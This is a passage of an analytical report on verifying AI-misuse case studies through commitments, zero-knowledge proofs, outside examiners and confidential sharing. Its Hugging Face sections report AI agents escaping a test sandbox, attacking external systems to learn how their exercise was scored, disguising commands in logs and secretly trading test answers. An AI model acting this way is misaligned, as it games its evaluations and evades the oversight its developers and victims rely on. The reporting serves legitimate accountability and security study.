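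The dates are the weakest part. Anthropic states that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates in its first months, so its dates for when findings became public were also wrong. An entry dated June that first appeared in August proves only that Anthropic had the document by August.

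This can matter for deciding who found a flaw first. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, counted 18 findings that were already patched when Anthropic reported them. Anthropic may have found those flaws early and been slow to report them, but dates from its own records can't prove it.

Outside timestamping would fix this for new entries. Anthropic would send each hash to an independent service, which would add the current time and sign the result without ever seeing the document. Anthropic could also put the hash somewhere it can't edit later, such as a newspaper or a public blockchain. It could build a hash tree over the whole ledger and timestamp the top hash after each update, instead of getting 7,349 separate timestamps. A timestamp only proves that a document existed by the time on the stamp, so it can't confirm the older dates.

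### What a commitment leaves open

Even when its date is certain, a commitment shows only that a record has not changed since then, and the record may have been false from the start. Carlini and colleagues wrote that their own hashed files "could be empty". Larkspur could invent a gang in March, commit to a fake log the same day and reveal it in September, and every hash would match.

The ledger has already contained a more ordinary kind of error, duplicate entries. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals because many of the findings it had reported duplicated its other findings. Two write-ups of the same flaw have different hashes, so both entries had looked valid.

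Commitments also don't show whether the chosen cases are typical. Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public had seen only a "highlight reel" of the model's successes, without the rate of false alarms. The ledger and its statistics have since partly addressed that complaint. But Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, more than five times the number of ledger entries, and outsiders can't use the hashes to examine the rest.

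Once a document describing a software flaw is opened, anyone with the right version of the program can test whether the flaw exists, which removes most of the doubt. Anthropic also had outside security firms test thousands of flaws beforehand. A misuse log is harder to judge because, after Larkspur has opened it, readers still have to decide whether the sessions took place.

An early commitment can help outsiders judge whether a log is real when other evidence turns up later. Suppose that in June four manufacturers, none of which has heard from Larkspur, tell the police which fake invoices they paid and for how much. If the log that Larkspur committed to in March contains the same companies and amounts, the log is very unlikely to be invented. The commitment is much weaker evidence if Larkspur makes it after the victims have spoken.

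A hash of the logs, published with the original report, would also have helped when Anthropic corrected the request rate it had reported for GTG-1002. Anthropic could have shown an examiner that the corrected figure came from the same data. Attackers would have learned nothing from the hash, so there was little reason not to publish one.

### Google's hidden quantum circuits

Readers of a commitment have to wait until the record is released, but a zero-knowledge proof lets them check a claim about the record immediately. Suppose a program reads a log and prints the number of requests that the model refused. Without showing anyone a line of the secret log, Larkspur could run the program on it and publish the log's hash, the total of 12, and a proof that this exact program printed 12 when it read the log with that hash.

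Google published a proof of this kind in March 2026, about a future attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the web's traffic. Everyone can see a user's public key, but today's computers can't work out the matching private key. A large quantum computer could do so with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. How large it has to be depends on the *circuit*, the list of operations it carries out. The main resources a circuit needs are qubits, which serve as the machine's memory, and Toffoli gates, operations that take up most of the running time.

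*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports two circuits. One could break a key with at most 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other with 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The earlier design with the fewest gates needed about 200 million. Google wanted cryptocurrency communities to see how close the danger was, and expected them to distrust a number without evidence, but it thought the circuits themselves might help an attacker. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote that Google had consulted the US government, and urged other research teams to follow its example.

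Google wrote a program to check its secret circuit. The program computed the circuit's hash, generated 9,024 test problems, simulated the circuit on all of them, and counted the qubits and gates. Google ran the program inside SP1, software that records every step a program takes and turns the record into a proof. Each step has to follow from the one before by fixed rules. SP1 encodes the record so that a short check will almost certainly detect a step that breaks the rules. A final layer of cryptography hides the data.

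Google could not choose the test problems itself, or it might have picked ones that a faulty circuit happened to solve. The program therefore derived them from the circuit's own data, so that any change to the circuit also changed the tests. If the circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most

0.99<sup>9,024</sup> ≈ 2<sup>−130</sup>

Being right 99% of the time is enough, because Shor's algorithm tolerates a few errors.

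The tests covered only point addition, the most expensive part of the attack, which a quantum computer would have to repeat 28 times. In the version with fewer qubits, the proof allows up to 2.7 million Toffoli gates for each repetition, and looking up stored values adds another 3 × 2<sup>16</sup>. Readers can work out the total for themselves:

28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million

This is within the 90 million that Google announced.

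A proof's public statement needs as much care as a published excerpt. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that their statement revealed two facts about the circuit's general design, but every recent paper on the subject had used the same design. They also noted that their proof relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge it.

### A better proof of a worse circuit

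About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits used ordinary computers to forge such a proof and published it. The proof was for a circuit with fewer qubits than either of Google's, less than half the operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's own verification software accepted it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the circuit was useless.

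The cryptography worked as intended, but the program that checked the circuit had bugs. It didn't check that the secret input was well formed, presumably because extra checks would have made the proof take more computation to produce. Trail of Bits could therefore give it a malformed circuit and make it carry out Toffoli gates without counting them. Another bug let the circuit erase information in a way that a quantum circuit can't. The forged circuit actually used almost 6 million Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as Google's.

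Any expert would have been suspicious of a claim of zero gates. But Trail of Bits could have claimed any number, including a believable improvement of 10%, and other researchers could not have told the forged proof from a real one. A dishonest group could have used such a forgery to frighten cryptocurrency owners. Google fixed the bugs, and its own results remained valid.

Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published the checking program with good documentation. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move trust to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers rather than eliminating it. For a misuse case, a developer would have to publish the program that tests its log, and someone with the right skills would have to try to fool that program before anyone relied on the result.

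### How others rebuilt the circuits

Other researchers took about two months to work out how to build circuits similar to Google's, though nobody extracted Google's own circuits from the proof. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presents two complete designs that need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5 to 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

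Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the improvement, congratulated him the same day. Four months before the proof, Gidney's team had published a more efficient way to multiply numbers on a quantum computer, in a paper about a different problem. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive step in point addition, so anyone who read the earlier paper could make the connection. Gidney (2026) wrote in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the team had not expected the secret to last the year.

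An open contest then produced better circuits than either team. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 people and their AI agents took part, and that each could build on the others' published work. By July 26, the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates in their best circuit was less than half that of Google's. That circuit solved a slightly easier version of the problem, so they also built one that fits the full attack.

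| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates for one point addition |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 1,164 | 0 claimed, 6.0 million used |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Long and colleagues, for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

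Long and colleagues warn against an exact ranking because the teams counted some resources differently and accepted different error rates. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both their paper and Google's.

Gidney now thinks that Google should have published openly, and gives three reasons why such proofs fail to protect secrets. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals or governments also learn from the announcement whom to threaten if they want the details.

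The open circuits are better evidence for Google's claim than its proof was, because experts can inspect every part of them. The secrecy probably had little effect on security, since no existing quantum computer could have run the attack.

Gidney's first two reasons apply to some misuse cases but not to others. If a developer proved that a short prompt gets past its model's safeguards, without revealing the prompt, attackers would know that it was worth searching for one. But nobody can deduce the names of Larkspur's victims from knowledge of how invoice fraud works. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore safer for facts about particular people and events than for methods.

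### Earlier proofs about software flaws

Before Google's proof, researchers had mostly tested such proofs on software flaws that were already public. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for much of this work through a program called SIEVE. It hoped to help people who find a flaw convince the software's maker that it is real without revealing the details. Trail of Bits' *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020) announced the company's part in the program, six years before the company forged Google's proof.

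DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) described the first results. The research company Galois took about eight minutes to convince another party that it knew how to trigger a memory error in a small image converter. Trail of Bits locked a smart lock, discarded the key, and proved that it could use a flaw in the chip to open the lock, without revealing the flaw.

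Galois and its partners then moved on to widely used software. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) proved that old versions of the encryption library OpenSSL contained Heartbleed, a flaw from 2014 that exposed passwords and keys in a server's memory. The proof took almost 37 hours and required the two sides to exchange 460 gigabytes of data. Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* reports that by March 2024 a proof for OpenSSL took under eight hours.

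The OpenSSL proof revealed the type of flaw and a limit on the number of steps the attack needed, but not which part of the program was at fault. A reader might still have searched for the flaw, as Schrottenloher searched for Google's circuits.

Cuéllar and colleagues also had to define a leak in terms a program could test. They marked the place where a user's password enters the software and the place where data leaves for the network. The test was whether a password from one connection came out through another. Anyone who checks the proof has to look at those marks and agree that they capture what "leak" means.

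This method requires a live exchange with each person to be convinced, which is practical for convincing a software maker but not the many readers of a case study. Google's type of proof is a small file that anyone can check at any time, so it would be much more practical for AI developers.

### Could it work for misuse cases?

A program can check Google's circuit because correct point addition has an exact definition. A program can also check some thefts of cryptocurrency, because the rules of a blockchain are themselves a program. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how someone could prove that a hidden series of transactions would drain an account, and suggests using such proofs to report flaws before anyone has fixed them.

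Misuse case studies mix exact facts with judgments. A program could count refusals in Larkspur's log or confirm that it contains the exact text of a fake invoice. For the same reason, Anthropic could prove that the Sputnik Africa post appeared word for word in a committed transcript without releasing the rest of the session. Most of the more important claims would still depend on someone's interpretation:

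| Claim | What a program could check in the log | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The activity took place | It contains the text of an invoice that a victim received | That the gang sent it |
| A named actor did it | Most logins fell within one country's office hours | That the users were Grey Heron |
| The model did certain things | The model wrote a script and ran it without errors | That the log is genuine |
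| The model contributed a stated share | The model issued 90% of the commands | How long the work would have taken without it |
| Stated harm followed | The replies mention payments of $600,000 | That the money changed hands |
| The response worked | The accounts made no requests after the ban | That the gang didn't move to another service |

It is even harder to prove that a state group carried out an attack. In the GTG-1002 case, a program could verify the operators' office hours or the overlaps with earlier attacks if someone supplied the data, but it could not establish whether these facts implicate the Chinese government. Larkspur could have an AI model read the log and prove that the model had labeled the users as state hackers, but readers would then have to trust that the label was correct.

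Proofs of exact facts have a problem too, because they don't show that the log is real. If Larkspur writes 3,140 fake requests and marks 12 as refused, the counting program will return those totals and the proof will be valid. Readers therefore have to trust whoever vouches for the log. Google's proof doesn't have this problem, because any circuit that passes the tests is a real solution, wherever it came from.

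*zkSBOM* (2026) is a close comparison. It lets a customer ask whether a supplier's confidential list of software components contains one with a known flaw, and returns a proof of the answer without showing the rest of the list. The proof can't reveal a component that the supplier left off the list.

A developer could make its logs more believable by committing to all of its traffic before it knows which sessions will matter. Every night, Larkspur could add a random number to each of that day's sessions, build one hash tree over all customers' sessions, and have an outside service timestamp the top hash. When it later published a case study, it could show that the gang's sessions were in the trees for March. To fake the campaign, Larkspur would have had to add false sessions in March, before it had announced anything.

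Customers could ask for the few hashes that connect their own sessions to the tree and check that Larkspur had recorded them correctly. If someone else finds an attacker's copy of a log, as Gambit Security did after the break-ins at Mexican government agencies, the developer could use the same trees to show that those sessions had been in its records all along. This wouldn't work for sessions the developer had already deleted, unless somebody else had kept both the text and the random number.

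Computing the hashes would take very little computation, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from them. Proofs about the contents would take more work, and few readers could check the program behind them. In most cases, letting a trusted outsider read the log would be simpler. A published hash would still be useful, because the outsider could state exactly which log they had read, and a second outsider could check that they had received the same one.

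## Examination by independent third parties

An attacker learns very little from an attestation, an outside examiner's signed statement, because it can leave out every prompt and line of code. The main danger is that the examiner's copy of the log leaks, but a developer can reduce that risk by having the examiner work in its offices. Readers, however, have to trust a stranger's account of evidence they can't see.

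### What an attestation has to state

Suppose Larkspur invites an examiner to check its case against the invoice gang. A useful attestation might read:

> Larkspur gave us the log whose hash it published in March. We drew 200 of the 4,000 actions in it at random and read each one in full. Larkspur decided which accounts belonged to the gang, and we could not check whether it had missed any. We asked for billing records and it refused. It paid us no fee but covered our computing costs. It removed two customers' names from this statement and changed nothing else.

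If the examiner dropped any of these sentences, Larkspur could mislead readers without anyone telling a lie.

"We reviewed the evidence" can mean reading every transcript or sitting through a presentation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, specified what it reviewed when it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Much of its information came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and METR added a few tests of its own. Readers can therefore tell that METR's assessment relied mostly on Anthropic's figures.

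An honest examiner can also reach the wrong conclusion if the developer chooses the records badly. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests, and found three. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the search had missed a separate batch of transcripts, and a wider search found another break-in from January 2026. An examiner could not have found it by sampling the original set, even at random.

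Examiners can test for gaps like this by comparing the log with a different record. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI added a broader set of 1,196.

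They then took 100 random messages from a board the agents had used to communicate and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Larkspur's examiner could do the same with fake invoices that manufacturers had kept. If the examiner picked 100 of these invoices at random and found them all in the log, the examiner could be 95% confident that the log held at least 97% of those the gang had sent.

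Readers also need to know what the examiner asked for and didn't get. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out good terms for disclosing this. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, arranged to spend six weeks from early December 2026 reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

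Payment is usually easy to disclose, but free services count as payment too. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. That seems reasonable, since three people could not have read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days without help.

An attestation should distinguish edits that remove secrets from edits that change conclusions. For the Mythos 5.1 summary, METR wrote a draft, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers can't tell from this whether Anthropic softened anything. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI allowed no more than 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR paraphrased other passages and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, so readers can see where the original wording is missing.

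### Measuring the model's share of the work

Larkspur's examiner finds that the model carried out 170 of the 200 sampled actions and the gang carried out the other 30. The model's share is 85%, and the usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.05

The true share for the whole log is therefore probably between 80% and 90%. The examiner would have to read about 800 actions to halve the margin of error.

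The margin of error covers only chance in which actions were sampled, not disagreements about whether a person or the model did the work. For example, in 20 of the 170 actions, a gang member may have dictated an email and the model only fixed the grammar. If the examiner counted those as human work, the model's share would fall to 75%, well outside the margin. An examiner should publish the rule for sorting actions, and preferably have two people sort them separately.

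The result changes far more if "share of the work" means human hours. The examiner estimates how long a person would have needed for each of the model's actions, and how long the gang spent on its own:

| Who did it | Actions in the sample | Average time for a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 170 | 3 minutes | 8.5 hours |
| The gang | 30 | 40 minutes | 20 hours |

By this measure, the model did 8.5 of 28.5 hours of work, or about 30%.

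The 5-point margin doesn't apply to this figure. Suppose one of the gang's 30 actions was a ten-hour job, such as compiling the list of targets. If the random draw had missed it, the model's share would have come out at 46%.

The log also omits anything the gang did elsewhere. The full log is 20 times the size of the sample, so it represents about 170 hours of work by the model and 400 by the gang. If the gang spent another 280 hours opening bank accounts and phoning targets, the model did 170 of the 850 total hours, or 20%. On those figures, Larkspur's two criminals did the work of two and a half people rather than ten.

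In the GTG-1002 case, an examiner with access to the logs could have reported how Anthropic arrived at its 80 to 90% figure and also given the share in hours, without revealing anything about the attack.

### What two examinations established

Anthropic gave METR much more access in the autumn of 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

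METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which omits that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

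METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can learn what METR's staff believed after seeing it, but can't judge whether they would have agreed.

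METR could also compare Anthropic's private and public accounts, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

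METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public wording was accurate but did not show how close the estimate was to that threshold. An examiner could make a similar check on a misuse case by reading the investigators' internal file and reporting whether the developer sounded surer in public. For example, Larkspur's staff might have privately given even odds that the gang was Grey Heron.

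Examiners can reach firmer conclusions about software flaws because they can test each one. Anthropic had six outside security firms test findings from the project behind its public ledger. According to the company's dashboard, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November 2 and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%).

Anthropic gave priority to the most serious of the 37,966 findings its models had produced, so the 94.2% describes only the findings the firms reviewed. It also doesn't cover most of the flaws Anthropic has disclosed, since 3,225 of the 5,087 went straight to the software's maintainers without this check.

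The firms counted a finding as valid if the bug was real, even when someone had already reported it or the maintainers were unlikely to fix it. The public can conclude that the models found thousands of real bugs and that the firms rejected few of the findings they examined, but can't tell how many of the bugs matter. Anthropic considers the number of fixes a more reliable measure of impact, and maintainers had fixed 629 bugs by November.

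| Examination | What the examiners saw | Money | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | No fee, free use of models | Could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the key evidence |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | No fee, about $400,000 in free use of models | Could redact anything non-public |
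| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | No fee, computing costs covered | Can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |
| Six security firms | 6,376 possible software flaws | Anthropic engaged the firms | Anthropic publishes the totals |

### How the two sides' accounts of Hugging Face compare

Victims can publish their own records without asking the developer. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of how well a victim's account matches the developer's, although it was an accident rather than misuse. OpenAI had given its agents hacking exercises in a closed environment. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face on their own, looking for ways to cheat on the exercises.

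Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company didn't know whose agents they were and had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI named its own models five days after the disclosure. The disclosure is strong corroboration because Hugging Face had recognized AI agents from its own evidence before it heard OpenAI's account.

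The dates match as well. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which the company published later, covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, a period that includes roughly two and a half days inside its systems. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. The two companies had been in contact since July 20, so this agreement is weaker evidence than the first. Another step was confirmed by a third company, Modal, which rents out computing environments for running code. Its chief technology officer told Reuters that the agent had used an environment that a customer had left open to anyone (quoted in Willison, 2026).

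News reports also introduced errors. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reported that one of the models was in the system for two and a half days before carrying out the 17,600 actions. In Hugging Face's timeline, the 17,600 actions include those taken during the two and a half days.

Each company could describe only what it could see. Hugging Face described a single agent, while METR counted about 700 that took part. Hugging Face also could not have learned from its own logs why the agents attacked. METR found that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the exercise was scored.

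A victim is also unlikely to know when the developer first noticed a problem. OpenAI's first statement gave no date for this, as Smith pointed out in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*. OpenAI also told Reuters that its story had "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. OpenAI's technical report later gave the date as July 19, six days after the attack ended. The report also disclosed that an alert on June 27 had led staff to an earlier version of the agents' message board, and that the on-call team had seen no need to stop the test. OpenAI deserves credit for including this, since no victim could have exposed it.

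The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because METR estimated that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of them. The successful disguises it found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but they show that a log can be false even if the developer hands it over unedited. METR also had to rely on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. Larkspur's examiner should find out whether anything the gang or the model did could have altered the log.

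### What outside researchers found without permission

After the break-in, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer, who had no access to either company, studied files that the agents had left in public repositories. The files included working records from earlier runs, which helped to show how the agents operated, and login credentials for several services. HiddenLayer did not use the credentials, but an attacker could have found and used them.

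In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, probably OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about this for weeks. Volunteers began to extend the finding within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) then cited six independent investigations and counted more than ten websites that OpenAI had not disclosed. The volunteers moved this fast because the original story gave them a specific kind of trace to look for.

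Transluce and its collaborators studied AI agents' activity using public web archives, which save copies of pages on request and so had recorded what the agents asked for. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on June 17, including a crude hacking attempt that failed. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those used a combination of search terms that matches one question in a public test of AI web searching. The agents were apparently trying to look up school statistics.

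Anyone can download the data and repeat the count. The tag alone would be weak evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, since anyone could type it, but Cable and colleagues had also linked similar activity to OpenAI in an earlier study. They found similar tactics in 899 requests to Canada's national archive, 13 of which contained attacks, but did not confidently attribute those requests to OpenAI. Publishing the requests gave attackers little help, because the attempts were basic and had failed. The group also told the Department of Education five days before publishing.

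This line of research also found activity earlier than any previously known. OpenAI's technical report begins with an agent that tried to get around its restrictions on May 8. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that Cable and colleagues traced agents probing public data providers for weaknesses to as early as March. OpenAI's report covers only what led up to the Hugging Face break-in, so the earlier activity doesn't make it wrong. But a reader who had only that report would have thought the behavior started about two months later than it did.

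Criminals rarely leave a public record of what they did. Investigators sometimes find logs on a hacked server, but it can be hard to tell whose they are. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a copy of Claude whose session history went back months before the attacks. The early sessions belonged to a software developer who was working on website design and whose machine the hackers had broken into in February 2026. Anyone who treated the whole history as the hackers' work would have accused an innocent person and overstated how long the hackers had used Claude.

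### Whom the examiner depends on

Even an examiner who takes no fee needs the developer's goodwill to be invited back. METR was unusually open about this in its Hugging Face report, writing that it had worried about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry had affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction. METR stood by its conclusions, and readers have no particular reason to doubt them, but a harsher examiner might have written a different report and not been invited back.

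Examiners also depend on employees who are willing to talk. METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth during that investigation. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers. One of them said the stated problem was how they had communicated with METR. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them over safety concerns.

Employees may be careful about what they tell an examiner, so an attestation should state whether managers attended the interviews and whether staff could speak in confidence.

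Outside examination may soon become more routine. Six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. These audits would do little for misuse case studies unless the auditors also check what the companies publish.

Auditors could also test claims that a response worked. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. An auditor at Larkspur could open accounts, imitate the gang's methods and see how long the accounts lasted. The auditor would have to keep the details private, because a list of methods that still worked would help the next gang.

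*Stateless Attribution* (2017), from the research organization RAND, proposed a more independent arrangement for naming the culprits behind major cyberattacks. It called for an international body of technical and policy experts with no government representatives, because readers tend to suspect governments of blaming their rivals. The body would investigate with the victim's cooperation and publish its findings for others to review.

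This would work well for ordinary break-ins, where the victim owns much of the evidence. In Larkspur's case, such a body could collect the fake invoices and bank records from the manufacturers without Larkspur's help. But it would still need Larkspur to give it access to the transcript to find out what the model did.

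## Confidential disclosure to companies and governments

A trusted party receives private evidence to act on it, unlike an outside examiner, who reads it and reports a conclusion to the public. For example, a company can search its network for the attacker's servers, and another AI developer can ban the same people. Attackers learn nothing as long as nobody leaks, but the public usually learns only that some sharing happened. People in computer security have relied on this kind of sharing for more than twenty years, and some recipients have leaked what they received.

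### Labels that limit further sharing

Security teams often mark what they share with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines who may receive information under each label. Larkspur could use them like this:

| Label | Who may receive the information | Example from the invoice case |
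|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals the source told | The name of a victim who paid, told to one detective |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know | A pretext that the model accepted, sent to another developer |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organization's clients who need to know | Addresses of the gang's servers, sent to a security company |
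| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A description of how the gang chooses its targets |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The subject line of the fake invoice |

Information marked AMBER can spread widely. A security company with 5,000 clients could give the gang's server addresses to every client that needs them for protection. GREEN allows even wider sharing, within a community. If the source doesn't define that community, recipients assume it means everyone in cyber defense, and a group that large may include people who also help attackers.

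Recipients need the source's explicit permission to share more widely than the label allows. But the labels are only a convention, so Larkspur would need a contract to sue someone who ignored them. FIRST also notes that the labels don't affect freedom-of-information laws, so marking a document RED before sending it to a government agency wouldn't alone keep it out of a public records request.

### Sharing centers and early warnings

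Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, through which competitors such as banks warn each other about attacks. Software companies can also warn defenders early about flaws in their products. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) sends security companies details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases its monthly patches, so that they can update their own security products before attackers can study the patches.

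Microsoft requires members to sign a nondisclosure agreement and sell products that actively protect Microsoft's customers. Members must build the protections themselves from the information they receive, and they can't make or sell tools for attacking networks. They must also tell Microsoft if anyone can require them to report vulnerabilities.

Microsoft gives more notice to members it trusts more. The lowest tier gets six hours, the next gets 24 hours, and experienced partners that share their own data get five days. A fourth tier, open by invitation only, helps Microsoft test its guidance before the others see it. Members report back 10 days after the patches come out, and again after 30 days with a list of the flaws they now protect against. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that don't meet its requirements.

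Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* describes the entry rules as objective and measurable, but leaves the final decision to Microsoft's "sole discretion". This makes sense because an applicant could meet every written rule and still be unsafe to trust with confidential information.

An AI developer could benefit from asking for reports like the ones that members send back. If Larkspur gave the gang's server addresses to ten companies and asked each one how many matches it found, Larkspur would know whether the sharing had helped anyone and could publish the total number of matches.

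### How MAPP leaked

The best-established leak happened in 2012. On March 13, Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw that it had already described to MAPP members. Two days later, it learned of public code that used the flaw to crash computers. Microsoft said in a statement that the code appeared to match what members had received (Wee, 2012, *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*).

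In May, *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that a Chinese security company, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its nondisclosure agreement and that Microsoft had removed it from the program. Microsoft also said it had strengthened its controls, but didn't describe them or explain how the information got from DPTech to the open web. The damage was probably modest, since a patch was already available and Microsoft knew of no public code that would let an attacker take over a computer.

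Later suspicions involved much worse attacks but were based on weaker evidence. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reported that in 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in Exchange, its email server software. A global hacking campaign followed, which Microsoft blamed on a Chinese espionage group.

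In July 2025, attackers broke into more than 400 companies and government agencies through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. The victims included the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers working for the Chinese government, which denied involvement.

The suspicion of a leak rests mainly on timing. Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that Microsoft notified MAPP members on June 24, July 3 and July 7, and first saw attempts to exploit the flaws on July 7. Dustin Childs, a researcher at Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, gave a similar timeline in SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* and explained that the first notice goes out two weeks before the patch. That puts the patch on July 8, the day after those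 attempts, so the first attackers can't have learned about the flaws by studying the patch.

A leak from MAPP is plausible, but nobody has publicly established one, and the attackers could have learned about the flaws in another way. A researcher had discovered the problem in May, so other people knew about it before MAPP members did, and attackers sometimes find the same flaw independently. Microsoft investigated a possible leak but told Bloomberg only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause", and it declined to tell Reuters where the investigation stood.

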